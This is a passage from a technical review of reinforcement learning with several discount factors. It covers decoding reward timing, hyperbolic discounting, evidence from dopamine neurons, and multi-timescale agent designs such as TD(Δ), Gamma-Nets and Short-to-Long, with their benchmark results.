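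In practice the main problem is noise. Suppose two timelines are identical except that one has extra rewards of 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1 on five successive steps, starting after a delay of 10. Their values differ by

γ¹⁰ − 4γ¹¹ + 6γ¹² − 4γ¹³ + γ¹⁴ = γ¹⁰(1 − γ)⁴

For γ between 0 and 1, this difference never exceeds 0.00023, so extra rewards as large as 6 barely change the value at any discount factor. An exact inversion recovers the rewards from the values, so errors of about 0.0002 in the values can cause swings of 6 in the decoded timeline. Adding more heads has limited benefit, because heads with similar discount factors produce nearly identical equations.

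The usual remedy is regularization, which here means preferring a timeline without large swings when many timelines fit the values almost equally well. Masset and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits the possible timelines into patterns and measures how strongly each affects the values. An exact inverse divides by that strength, which magnifies the noise in weak patterns, so a regularized inverse suppresses those patterns.

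Several value estimates together show the timing of rewards only approximately. A reward at one precise moment appears as a spread of likely times, and the spread is wider for distant rewards because the discount weights change less at long delays. With γ = 0.9, the weight falls by 0.1 between delays of 0 and 1 steps, but by only 0.0015 between 40 and 41 steps. The doctoral thesis *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Sousa, 2024) relates this to the known tendency of animals' errors in judging a time interval to grow in proportion to its length.

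### Building other discount curves

An agent that only wants to weight delays differently can skip the inversion and add up the values directly. If the value at γᵢ has weight wᵢ in the sum, a reward t steps away has a total weight of w₁γ₁ᵗ + w₂γ₂ᵗ + …, which is a new discount curve. One choice of weights gives the hyperbolic curve exactly:

∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ = [γᵏᵗ⁺¹/(kt + 1)]₀¹ = 1/(1 + kt)

With k = 1, the integral is a plain average of the curves γᵗ over all discount factors from 0 to 1. For other values of k, each γ in the average becomes γᵏ. An agent has a finite number of heads, so it can only approximate the integral. The table shows how closely 10 and 100 evenly spaced discount factors approximate it when k = 1.

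| Delay in steps | Hyperbolic weight | Average of 10 curves | Average of 100 curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0868 | 0.0909 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0006 | 0.0095 |

With ten curves, the largest discount factor is 0.95, and the weight at 100 steps is about one-seventeenth of the hyperbola's. The long tail of the hyperbola comes almost entirely from discount factors close to 1, whose values are the hardest to learn.

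If no weight is negative, a mixture of discount curves always falls with delay and flattens out as it falls. Negative weights allow other shapes. For example, subtracting the value at γ = 0.9 from the value at γ = 0.99 gives a discount curve that is zero for an immediate reward, peaks at a delay of about 25 steps, and then declines. In principle the agent could also approximate a sharp cut-off, but that requires large weights of opposite signs, which magnify errors in the values just as an exact inversion does.

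Neuroscientists were interested in such mixtures before deep reinforcement learning existed, because people and animals often discount hyperbolically in experiments. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) simulated an animal as a population of "micro-agents" that voted on what to do, each with its own discount factor drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To measure how the whole population discounted, the researchers offered the simulated animal two delayed rewards of different sizes and varied one delay until it chose both equally often. The resulting curve was close to hyperbolic, although every micro-agent discounted exponentially. Adding micro-agents with high discount factors made the curve shallower, and adding ones with low discount factors made it steeper.

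Kurth-Nelson and Redish also found that each discount factor needs its own set of values. They compared a single state that lasts ten steps with a chain of ten states that last one step each. The wait is the same in both, so the discounting should be too. If an agent applies 1/(1 + t) directly to each transition, a reward after the single long state gets a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09. A reward after the chain is halved ten times, which leaves a weight of about 0.001. Micro-agents that shared one table of values had the same problem. When each kept its own table, discounting was hyperbolic in both versions. The Bellman equation holds for each discount factor separately, so the agent has to learn the values first and average them afterwards.

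### Four tasks for artificial agents

The micro-agents acted on their combined values, so the whole agent tried to maximise that mixture. Masset and colleagues instead gave the values to a separate neural network as input, and trained that network on a different objective.

Masset and colleagues describe the simulations in a 2023 preprint. In most of them, an agent moves along a track of 15 states. A cue at the start predicts a reward, whose size and position stay fixed within an episode but can change between episodes. In each episode the agent learns the cue's value from scratch by temporal-difference learning, using one, two or three of the discount factors 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. A small network then has to answer a question about the future from these values alone. Random variation in the learning stops the network from memorising the exact value for each case. To keep the comparison fair,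 the agent with one discount factor learns three separate noisy copies of its value.

In one task, the network had to report the delay before a reward, from 1 to 15 steps, while the size of the reward also varied from 1 to 15. A network with values at only one discount factor could not do this reliably, for the reason the first table illustrates. Estimates of the delay generally became more precise with more discount factors.

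In another task, the network had to report the reward's hyperbolic value, R/(1 + 0.9t). Again, it succeeded with several discount factors but not with one. The delays were at most eight steps and the reward had four possible sizes, so there were only 32 combinations of size and delay. The network could learn to identify the combination from the value estimates and report the matching answer, without approximating the whole hyperbola, which ten evenly spaced curves fit poorly at long delays.

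A third task tested whether the agent could find the delay before it had finished learning. All value estimates started at zero, and the agent experienced the reward a varying number of times. With one discount factor, a low value might mean that the reward was far away or that the agent had rarely encountered it. The ratio between discount factors does not have this problem. For a state d steps before the reward, write the current estimate as γᵈU. On a step without reward, the temporal-difference update is then

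γᵈU ← γᵈU + α(γ × γᵈ⁻¹U′ − γᵈU), and so U ← U + α(U′ − U)

Here α is the learning rate and U′ is the value of U at the next state. The equation no longer contains the discount factor, so U grows at the same rate for every head. If the agent in the earlier example has learned 30% of each value, its estimates are 0.36 and 2.45. Their ratio still gives a delay of 20 steps, although the estimated size is only 3.

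The proof in the preprint assumes that rewards always arrive at the same time and that all heads start from the same baseline and share learning settings. It also covers only values stored in a table. The heads of a neural network share features and can learn at different speeds, so their ratios may be misleading early in training.

The preprint's fourth task is a maze with two branching points. Most states give a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5, but one route leads to certain rewards of 1. The agent sees only three runs through the maze before it has to choose. A low discount factor works best when the certain reward is close, because it excludes most of the later random rewards, but it shrinks a distant reward to almost nothing. At γ = 0.6, for example, a reward of 1 five steps away contributes 0.08 to the value, less than a typical random reward on the next step. An agent with only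 γ = 0.99 chose correctly 83% of the time, more often than one with only 0.6, and an agent with both reached 94%.

A result from Masset and colleagues refines the earlier finding that a short horizon helps when data are scarce. In a simulated maze with a few large rewards and penalties, they estimated values from just two runs and compared the estimates' ranking of the maze's locations with the true ranking at γ = 0.99. Low discount factors gave more accurate estimates when the runs began close to the large rewards and penalties, while high discount factors did so when the runs began further away. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task of landing a spacecraft. The most accurate horizon therefore varies within a single task, and an agent with several value estimates can learn which to rely on in each situation.

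In all four tasks, the network's goal was to give the right answer or choose the right branch. The results show that several values contain useful information about timing, but not that an agent should maximise a mixture of those values. The tasks were also small, and most involved just one reward, so they didn't test the hard problem of decoding a long timeline with many rewards.

### Many discount factors in the dopamine system

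Masset and colleagues then looked for the same diversity in mice. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more than usual when events turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse, much as a temporal-difference error rises and falls. When an unexpected cue predicts a reward, the error is roughly the discounted value of that reward. Comparing a neuron's responses to cues that predict different delays therefore shows how steeply the neuron discounts. If the response halves with each extra second of delay, the neuron's discount factor is 0.5 per second.

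In the experiment, four odours signalled to mice that water would arrive after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers recorded from 78 neurons, identified as dopamine neurons by their response to pulses of light, and analysed the 50 that responded strongly enough and gave a usable fit. The estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A neuron one standard deviation below the average gives a reward 3.75 seconds away a weight of 0.02, while a neuron one standard deviation above gives it a weight of 0.38. Masset told Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology that researchers had previously taken this variability for noise.

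An exponential curve fitted the individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one. The average advantage was small, about 0.015 in R² (where 1 is a perfect fit), but consistent across neurons. An earlier study of monkeys had found hyperbolic discounting in single dopamine neurons. Masset and colleagues argue that the earlier study's method biased it toward this result, because it measured the response at zero delay using unannounced rewards, and surprise makes such responses unusually large. If single neurons do discount exponentially, an animal could still discount hyperbolically by combining them, as in the model of Kurth-Nelson and Redish.

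The researchers also tested whether they could decode reward times from the population's responses. They estimated each neuron's discount factor from half the trials, built the matrix L, and applied its regularized inverse to responses from the other half. The decoded reward times closely matched the real ones, and the match disappeared when they shuffled the neurons' identities. The decoder beat a model with a single discount factor at every delay except the shortest.

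A second experiment used a virtual-reality corridor that moved past the mouse at a fixed speed and ended in a reward after about seven seconds. Of 90 dopamine neurons, 53 became significantly more active towards the end and 32 became less active. Differences in γ can explain both patterns. Suppose the value rises from 5 to 6 in one step without a reward. The temporal-difference error is 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 0.4 for a neuron with γ = 0.9, but 0.8 × 6 − 5 = −0.2 for a neuron with γ = 0.8.

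This explanation assumes that all the neurons use the same value function, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each timescale has its own values. Masset and colleagues obtained similar results from a model with separate values and a shared expectation of when the reward will come. The corridor data therefore support a range of discount factors, but don't show whether the brain keeps a separate value estimate for each.

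The researchers recorded 43 neurons in both tasks on the same day. The discount factors estimated from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. This suggests that the discount factor is partly a stable property of the cell, but one estimate accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Some of the difference between the estimates must be measurement error, since each comes from a limited number of trials.

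The evidence on behaviour is weaker. The mice began licking later when the odour predicted a longer wait, so they had learned the delays, but they could have learned them in some other way. A decoder's success shows that the dopamine neurons contain the information, but not whether the mouse uses it to decide when to lick.

### Evidence from other laboratories

Sousa's thesis, whose main experiment also appears in *Nature* as *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), goes further towards connecting the neurons with behaviour. It analyses 43 dopamine neurons from six mice, which learned odours that predicted the same amount of water after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds. The neurons again discounted at different rates. The reward time decoded from them was earlier on trials when the mice started licking early, and later on trials when they started late. Average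 licking can't provide this trial-by-trial link between decoded time and licking, but the link is still a correlation, and something else, such as the animal's alertness, could have shifted both.

Sousa also decoded reward size. A fifth odour predicted a variable amount of water after 3 seconds. Some neurons respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, and others do the opposite, so their estimates settle at high or low points in the range of possible rewards. Together, these estimates indicate how likely each amount is. Sousa corrected for both kinds of variation between neurons and estimated a map of reward sizes and times from 450 milliseconds of activity after the odour. Such a map can distinguish a guaranteed reward of 10 from an even chance of 20 or nothing. After a run of large rewards, the decoded size increased but the decoded time didn't change, as expected if the neurons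 carry separate information about the two.

In a simulation in the thesis, a foraging mouse chooses between patches that offer different amounts of food after different waits. If the night is nearly over, a mouse that knows only one value for each patch has to learn new values by trial and error. A mouse that knows how much food each patch offers, and after how long, can give less weight to long waits and change its choice at once.

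When the researchers removed the odour with the longest delay, the neurons began to discount more steeply, so their discount factors were not fixed. Removing the shortest delay had no statistically significant effect. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.45 between tasks, since neurons could keep roughly the same order while the whole population shifts. But a decoder would have to account for the shift, because the inversion depends on the discount factors. There were also signs of measurement problems. Five neurons had estimated discount factors above 1, which would mean that a delay made a reward more valuable. Three of these came from sessions without the 0-second odour, and the estimates no longer differed significantly from 1 after Sousa substituted another response for the missing one.

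In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found differences in timescale between brain regions rather than between single neurons. They measured dopamine release in three parts of the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, while rats performed tasks for sugar pellets. In one task, the chance of a reward changed without warning. Dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in detailed movement, depended mainly on the most recent rewards. Dopamine in the ventral striatum, which helps organise behaviour over longer periods, reflected a much longer history of rewards, and dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum fell in between.

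In a second task, three tones signaled a 75%, 25% or 0% chance of a pellet a few seconds later. The dorsolateral striatum hardly responded to the tones, as expected if it discounts so steeply that a reward a few seconds away has little value. The ventral striatum still responded to all three, including the 0% tone, after 15 days and 3,600 trials. Mohebi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a neural network that learned values with time constants of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds. A horizon of 1,000 seconds covers dozens of trials, so mostly the same future rewards follow every tone, and the tones differ little in value relative to that shared total. Naik and colleagues described the same problem in artificial agents.

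Monkeys show a similar regional difference. In *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals*, a discount factor (γ) of 0.66 best explained the activity of an example dopamine neuron in the lower, inner part of the midbrain, while a neuron in the upper, outer part followed only the immediate reward (γ = 0). *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes a possible mechanism. It reports that input from the striatum first excites and then inhibits dopamine neurons, and that the ratio of excitation to inhibition acts as the discount factor. If this ratio varies across the brain, the discount factor would vary too.

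*Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (Kato and Morita, 2025) proposes instead that learned values fade over time, faster in some regions of the striatum than in others. In the paper's basic simulation, an agent passes through five states to a reward, and every value shrinks by 1% on each step. Learning and forgetting balance when each state's value is about three quarters of the next one's, so the agent seems to discount at about 0.75 per step even though γ is 1. Forgetting also keeps the estimates too low, so the temporal-difference error never disappears and grows as the reward approaches. Kato and Morita use this to explain why dopamine rises gradually in some experiments but not in others.

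Differences in forgetting between neurons could also mimic the range of discount factors in the odour experiments. A decoder needs only values that fall with delay at different rates, so it could still recover reward times. But each neuron's estimated discount factor would then partly measure how quickly its associated values fade.

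## How are values at several timescales learned, and do they improve performance?

An agent that stores its values in tables can keep one table for each discount factor. A neural network computes all its values from the same screen image or sensor readings, so its designer has to decide how much of that computation the timescales should share. Designs from 2019 and 2020 put every timescale in one network. *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) gives each timescale its own network and controls what passes between them.

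### Many heads on one network

Fedus and colleagues used the simplest design, ten heads on one shared network, in an agent that plays Atari video games. Each head adds only a single layer of weights, and the largest discount factor is 0.99. When the agent takes action a in state s, earns reward r and reaches state s′, the head with discount factor γᵢ learns from its own temporal-difference error:

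δᵢ = r + γᵢ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)

All ten errors adjust the shared layers. The extra heads cost little because most of the computation happens in the shared layers.

The researchers added these heads to Rainbow, a strong Atari agent that combines several improvements to Q-learning. The version that acted on a hyperbolic mixture of the heads beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three runs each. The extra heads helped nearly as much when the agent acted on a single exponential head.

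They then tried the single-exponential version on 60 games. It scored higher than Rainbow on 39, lower on 18 and the same on three. Some changes were very large, such as the rise from 11,792 to 64,985 in Seaquest and the fall from 21,591 to 889 in Private Eye. With only three runs per game, one failed run can change an average a lot, so the overall count is better evidence than any single game.

The extra heads also worked poorly with prioritised replay, a part of Rainbow that stores past transitions and retrains most often on those with large errors. Each transition now had ten errors, and Fedus and colleagues averaged them to set its priority. Prioritised replay lowered a multi-head agent's scores on four of the ten games tested. Preliminary runs that used only the error of the head with the largest γ looked better.

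It isn't obvious that different discount factors should improve the features at all. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analysed a simplified case. Let Φ be a matrix with the features of every state, w a head's weights, R the expected rewards and P the transition probabilities under the policy. The head's values are Φw, and its errors change the features in the direction

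(R + γPΦw − Φw)wᵀ

If we average this expression over very many heads with fixed random weights, the reward term averages to zero because the weights are positive as often as negative, and wwᵀ averages to the identity matrix, I. This leaves −(I − γ̄P)Φ, where γ̄ is the average discount factor. Heads at 0.9 and 0.99 would then shape the features just as if they all had γ = 0.945, so using several timescales would add nothing. The exception is when the heads for each timescale start with weights in a separate (orthogonal) subspace, because each timescale then shapes its own part of the features.

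Ten heads with changing weights are far from this limit, so the analysis doesn't contradict the Atari results. But it suggests that part of the gain could come from making more predictions, whatever their horizons. Fedus and colleagues did not compare their agent with one that had ten heads at the same γ. Researchers still adopted multi-horizon prediction, and *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it among the auxiliary tasks that support feature learning.

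### Learning the differences between horizons

In *Separating value functions across time-scales*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019) used short-horizon values to help learn long-horizon ones. Their method, TD(Δ), orders the discount factors from smallest to largest, γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on. The network's first output, W₀, estimates the value at γ₀. Each later output estimates the difference between the value at its discount factor and the value at the one before, W_z = V_z − V_{z−1}, so the outputs add up to an estimate of the value at the largest γ.

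Subtracting the Bellman equations for two neighbouring discount factors gives a learning rule for the difference:

W_z(s) = E[γ_z V_z(s′) − γ_{z−1} V_{z−1}(s′)]

W_z(s) = E[(γ_z − γ_{z−1}) V_{z−1}(s′) + γ_z W_z(s′)]

The reward cancels because it appears in both equations, and the second line replaces V_z with V_{z−1} + W_z. The result is a Bellman equation in which the shorter-horizon value, times a constant, takes the place of the reward. Temporal-difference learning can therefore estimate each difference directly.

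In the column of five cells from the first section, cells C, B and A have values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 at γ = 0.9, and 1, 0.99 and 0.9801 at γ = 0.99. The differences are 0, 0.09 and 0.1701. For cell A, the rule gives 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.1701, which matches the difference found by subtraction.

Splitting the value this way has no effect by itself. Romoff and colleagues proved that if the values are weighted sums of fixed features and all the outputs use matching settings, then after every update the outputs add up to the same estimate that ordinary temporal-difference learning gives. Any benefit has to come from tuning each output separately. For example, an output with a four-step horizon can add up about four rewards before it bootstraps, while one with a longer horizon adds up more. The shorter sums are less noisy, but errors in the short-horizon values pass into the longer ones.

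Romoff and colleagues tested TD(Δ) with PPO on nine hard Atari games, with ten runs each. One baseline had the same number of value outputs but trained their sum as a single value. TD(Δ) did clearly better than the better baseline on four games and clearly worse on two. In Hero, where the agent earned about 13 rewards per 100 steps, the score rose from 23,511 to 29,074. In Zaxxon, with about one reward per 100 steps, it fell from 7,366 to 396. When rewards are rare, short-horizon values are close to zero most of the time, so they presumably help little in learning the longer-horizon values. Using only two outputs and lengthening the shortest horizon brought TD(Δ) back up to the baseline on the two games where it had done worse.

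*Composite Q-learning* (2019) extended TD(Δ) to agents that learn from stored experience. Adding up several stored rewards is harder to justify because they depend on actions chosen by an older policy, and the current policy might act differently. This makes it harder to use one of the settings TD(Δ) was designed to tune, the number of rewards to add up.

### The discount factor as an input

In both of these designs, the engineer chooses a fixed set of discount factors in advance. Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2020), in *Gamma-Nets*, instead gave γ to the network as an input alongside the state, so that one network can estimate the value at any γ in its training range. The error for each γ is

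δ = r + γV(s′, γ) − V(s, γ)

A single transition can train the network at any number of discount factors, because only γ changes in the formula. In their Atari tests, Sherstan and colleagues used eight on each step. Two always had horizons of 1 and 100 steps, and the others were random. They drew half of the random ones uniformly in γ, between 0 and 0.99, and half uniformly in the horizon. Using only the first method would have put about nine in ten of the random horizons below ten steps, and using only the second would have neglected short timescales. They also multiplied each error by 1 − γ, because values grow with the horizon and the largest errors would otherwise dominate training.

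In one test, a person steered a robot arm around a wire maze while a single network, designed to predict across many timescales, predicted the speed of the arm's shoulder joint. Its total error was lower than that of separate predictors at γ = 0.9, 0.967 and 0.983, and slightly higher at 0.99. In the Atari tests, the single network predicted the future rewards of agents that had already finished training, and it was slightly less accurate than separate networks for each γ. Even for horizons that no separate network had been trained on, interpolating between the two nearest separate networks was more accurate than using the single network.

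Sherstan and colleagues concluded that fixed heads would probably work best for an agent that needs predictions at several timescales, although their own network might need fewer weights. They tested only prediction and had no agent choose actions from these values, so the results don't show whether the design improves behaviour.

### Four networks, from short to long

Che and colleagues start from the problem that any bootstrapping agent's targets move as its estimates change, so features that suited the old targets may not suit the new ones. Short-horizon targets move less because they depend less on later estimates, but an agent that acted on a short horizon would ignore distant rewards. Short-to-Long therefore uses short-horizon networks only as a source of features.

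It trains four networks, with discount factors of 0.75, 11/12, 34/35 and 0.99. Their effective horizons are 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each update works as follows:

1. All four networks process the same experience, starting with the 4-step network.
2. After each block of layers, the 12-step network adds the 4-step network's features at the same depth to its own. The 35-step network does the same with the 12-step network's features, and the 100-step network with the 35-step network's.
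3. Each network computes a target with its own discount factor and compares it with its own estimate.
4. Each error adjusts only the network that made it.

In symbols, if fₖ is what network k computes at some depth, the features it passes on are

hₖ = fₖ + stop(hₖ₋₁)

The "stop" operation passes the features on unchanged but blocks the gradient, the signal used to adjust a network's weights to reduce an error. The 100-step network can therefore use the other networks' features, but training it doesn't change them. Because each network's features include those from the network before it, information from the 4-step network can reach the 100-step network.

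Only the 100-step network's values determine the agent's actions, so the agent has the same objective as an ordinary one with γ = 0.99.

### Why short-horizon targets move less

In the Atari experiments, the target combines returns of different lengths, with a setting λ = 0.65 that controls the balance:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁]

If the value estimate for the state k steps later rises by 1 and nothing else changes, the current target rises by γᵏ(1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹. At k = 32, γᵏ is 0.034 for γ = 0.9 and 0.725 for γ = 0.99. The λ factors are the same in both cases, so the target changes about 21 times less with γ = 0.9.

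The ratio is correct, but the effect on a single Atari target is negligible at either discount factor, because with λ = 0.65 the remaining factors multiply to less than one in a million after 32 steps. Nearly all of the target's dependence on later estimates comes from the next few steps. If all the later estimates rise by 1 together, the target rises by 0.97 at γ = 0.99 and by 0.76 at γ = 0.9.

This smaller difference builds up over repeated updates, because each round's targets are computed from the previous round's estimates. If the estimates move all the way to their targets each time, about 75% of the original rise remains after ten rounds at γ = 0.99, compared with 6% at γ = 0.9.

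Che and colleagues also measured how much the targets moved during training. On 16 games, they compared the mixed-horizon agent with a version whose four networks all had γ = 0.99. At 51 points in training, they recomputed the targets for the same recorded stretches of play. The targets of the first three networks moved less with mixed horizons in all 64 pairs of runs. Some of this is expected, since the sum of rewards over 4 steps is usually much smaller than over 100 and tends to change less. The researchers divided the movement by the spread of each network's targets after the first round of training. Long-horizon values have hardly started to grow at that point, so this probably corrects only part of the difference in scale.

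Their argument for blocking gradients uses a small model in which several heads share one feature. Each head's error influences that feature in proportion to (1 − c)/(1 − γ)², where c is the 0.97 or 0.76 calculated above. Long horizons dominate because of the divisor, which reflects their larger values and therefore larger errors. A head at γ = 0.99 has 11.6 times the influence of one at 0.9. If the four horizons of Short-to-Long shared a feature like this, the longest would have about two-thirds of the total influence, although its targets move the most. Sherstan and colleagues scaled down long-horizon errors to deal with a similar imbalance.

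### Results on games and simulated robots

On Atari, Che and colleagues compared Short-to-Long with a version of PQN built for large networks. PQN is a recent form of deep Q-learning that doesn't store past experience. They ran both agents four times on each of 57 games and scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's result. Short-to-Long finished training with the higher score on 40 games, and the median gain was 0.049. Counting only differences larger than 0.01, it scored higher on 36 games and lower on 10.

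It has about four times as many weights as the PQN agent, but training took only 12% longer on average because running the games took most of the time. The researchers used five of the games while developing the method. Training lasted 2.5 million steps per game, compared with 50 million for Fedus and colleagues, so the results cover early learning, and the advantage might shrink or grow with more training.

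The tests on simulated robots used two tasks with a dog and two with a humanoid. Che and colleagues combined these with two algorithms (SAC and DDPG), two optimisers, nine network sizes and five random seeds, for 720 matched pairs of runs. After a million steps, Short-to-Long had the higher return in 465 pairs (65%), and in more than half the pairs for each task. The average gain was 39 points on tasks with a maximum return of 1,000.

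The new agent's return was 12.7 points lower than the ordinary agent's on average over the first half of training, but 27 points higher over the second half and 35 points higher over the last quarter. Che and colleagues suggest that the short-horizon features need training before they are useful. This is plausible because the 100-step network initially receives features from three networks that have learned almost nothing. An engineer who can train for only a few hundred thousand steps might therefore do better with the ordinary agent.

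Results from fixed datasets of recorded robot movement were more mixed. The score averaged over training rose on six of nine datasets, and the average gain across all nine was 3.4 points. That average falls to about 1.6 without the dataset of expert play in the HalfCheetah running task, where the score rose by 17.8.

### What each part of the design contributes

Che and colleagues removed or changed the parts of Short-to-Long one at a time and repeated the Atari experiments. They also tested larger single networks and an updated version of Fedus and colleagues' design, which had four heads on a shared network and used the same four discount factors. The table shows mean scores over all 57 games.

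| Agent | Score at the end | Average over training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, one network | 0.932 | 0.316 |
| One network, widened to the size of Short-to-Long | 0.939 | 0.321 |
| Short-to-Long | 1.065 | 0.400 |
| No features passed between networks | 0.964 | 0.320 |
| Gradients not blocked | 0.968 | 0.327 |
| First three networks frozen at their random starting weights | 0.968 | 0.325 |
| All four networks at γ = 0.99 | 1.005 | 0.335 |
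| First three networks all at γ = 0.75 | 0.956 | 0.331 |
| First three horizons in reverse order (35, 12, 4) | 0.989 | 0.352 |
| Four heads on a shared network | 1.018 | 0.363 |
| Four heads on a shared network, widened to the size of Short-to-Long | 1.029 | 0.351 |

The row without feature passing gives a rough idea of the noise, because the 100-step network in that version gets nothing from the other three and should learn much like the ordinary agent. Its final score is 0.03 higher than the ordinary agent's, but its average over training is only 0.004 higher. The averages are therefore probably the better guide, and small differences in the first column may mean nothing.

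Extra size explains very little of Short-to-Long's improvement. Widening the ordinary network to the same number of weights raised its training average by only 0.005, compared with 0.084 for the full design. The features must also come from networks that learn, since features from random, frozen networks gave almost no benefit.

Four connected networks all at γ = 0.99 beat the ordinary agent, so part of the gain comes from combining several learning networks, whatever their horizons. This part is about a fifth of the total gain when scores are averaged over training, but more than half when only final scores are compared. Che and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.023 to 0.112 for the further benefit of mixed horizons over the course of training. Shortening the horizons without varying them didn't produce that benefit, since an agent with its first three networks all at γ =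 0.75 did no better than one with every network at 0.99. Reversing the order of the mixed horizons reduced performance less than giving the first three networks the same horizon, which suggests that the range of horizons matters more than the order in which features pass between networks.

An earlier experiment, in which a short-horizon network supplied features to a second network, also supports this. The best horizon for the short-horizon network was 8 steps in Qbert and Asterix, 10 in Phoenix, 32 in Seaquest and 64 in Breakout, so a spread of horizons may help partly because no single one suits every game. In Qbert and Phoenix, passing on only the output of that network's first stage raised the average score over training by 17%, and passing on deeper features raised it by 19% to 26%.

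Blocking the gradients was essential to the full design. Without it, the average score in the second half of training was 0.530, below the ordinary agent's 0.581. In a separate two-network comparison, blocking also did better on 42 of the 52 games not used in development. These results fit the theory that long-horizon errors spoil the other networks' features, but the experiments measured only scores, not the features themselves.

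The shared network with four heads did surprisingly well, reaching more than half of Short-to-Long's gain over training with a quarter of the weights, even though its errors all adjusted the same features. Separate networks did better on 35 of 57 games, and widening the shared network didn't close the gap. The two designs also weight and limit their updates differently, so the gap can't be attributed to separation alone. But the advantage of separate networks fits the exception in Lyle and Rowland's analysis, where different timescales help if each one shapes its own features.

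### Better features or a better objective?

These gains came without changing the agent's objective, so they are not evidence for replacing it. Short-to-Long acts to maximise return discounted at γ = 0.99 throughout, and so does the version of Rainbow that improved on 39 of 60 games.

The lack of a significant difference between the hyperbolic and exponential agents of Fedus and colleagues is only weak evidence against mixtures in general, because Atari games may rarely force the kind of choice between a near reward and a distant one where the objectives would disagree. (They expected hyperbolic discounting to help mainly when the agent also faces an unknown risk of the episode ending.)

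Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026), in *Q(γ_H)*, tested an agent that averaged its heads equally, with discount factors spaced to imitate hyperbolic discounting. On three small control tasks, it did 9% worse than a single-γ agent at balancing a pole, about 1% worse at swinging up a two-part arm, and 2% better at driving a weak car up a hill. These scores don't separate the effect of the extra heads from that of the new objective, but they show that an equal average can do worse than a single discount factor even when the agent also learns from the extra predictions. The paper's proposed agent, which changes the weights of its heads from state to state, beat both of these agents on all three tasks.

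## How should an agent act when its timescales disagree?

An agent's value estimates can favour different actions, but the agent can take only one. In the jackpot fork, going left is worth 10 and going right for the delayed reward of 200 is worth 200γ⁴. Suppose the agent has three heads, with γ = 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The first two favour left and the third favours right, so the choice depends on how the agent combines their estimates.

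| Way of combining the heads | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the values | 10 | 45.5 | Right |
| Multiply each value by 1 − γ, then average | 5.33 | 5.40 | Right, narrowly |
| Give each head one vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | Left |

A plain average gives the long-horizon head the most influence because it produces the largest values. Multiplying each head's values by 1 − γ makes a steady reward of 1 per step equal 1 at every timescale, and the result is almost a tie. Each of these methods builds in a different assumption about how much the delayed reward of 200 should count, so none of them is neutral.

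### Fixed weights and weights set by confidence

The simplest approach keeps each head's weight fixed across states, as Fedus and colleagues did in their hyperbolic agent. This combines the heads into a single discount curve that the agent follows everywhere, which can lead it to abandon its plans partway through. The agent also can't shorten its horizon where long-range estimates are poor or lengthen it where they are good.

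Albelaihi and Altahhan reweight the agent's five heads, whose γ ranges from 0.70 to 0.99, in each state according to the agent's confidence. For each action, the agent takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest of the five values, and a softmax turns these midpoints into action probabilities. Confidence is 0 when the probabilities are equal and approaches 1 as one action's probability approaches 1. Each head is assigned a position on an evenly spaced scale from 0 (shortest horizon) to 1 (longest), and it gets less weight the further that position is from the current confidence. At zero confidence, the shortest-horizon head gets 54% of the weight and the longest gets 3%.

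This rule makes the agent rely on short horizons early in training, when long-horizon values are least reliable. On the MountainCar task, where a weak car has to get up a hill, the average γ under these weights rose only from 0.782 to 0.816 during training. It varied more across states, from 0.773 to 0.951, so the weights depended on the state.

Confidence is an imperfect guide to the right horizon, though. Two actions may have nearly equal values because they are equally good. The softmax also uses a fixed temperature, so multiplying every reward by ten would make the agent more confident and lengthen its horizon without changing the task.

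Albelaihi and Altahhan compared their adaptive agent with four standard algorithms on eight small tasks, after choosing the best γ for each algorithm and task. Averaged over training, their agent came first on two tasks, MountainCar (by 6.0%) and Acrobot (by 2.1%). On LunarLander, its average return was −122.6, compared with −116.1 for Q-learning at γ = 0.99. An engineer who doesn't know the best γ may prefer the adaptive agent, since it came close to the tuned algorithms on most tasks without a search for γ.

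### Learning the weights from undiscounted reward

The mixture agent of Samiei and colleagues learns its mixture weights. Each of its ten tables learns with Expected SARSA, a form of temporal-difference learning whose target averages the next state's Q-values over the actions the current policy might take. All ten tables therefore estimate the value of the policy the agent follows. Albelaihi and Altahhan's heads use Q-learning instead, so each head estimates values for a policy that later picks that head's highest-valued actions, and their mixture adds up values for different policies.

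A small gating network outputs a score for each table in the current state, and a softmax turns the scores into weights wᵢ. The mixed value is Q_mix = Σ wᵢQᵢ. The agent usually takes the action with the highest mixed value and occasionally a random one. To train the gate, it computes an error without discounting:

δ = r + E[Q_mix(s′, a′)] − Q_mix(s, a)

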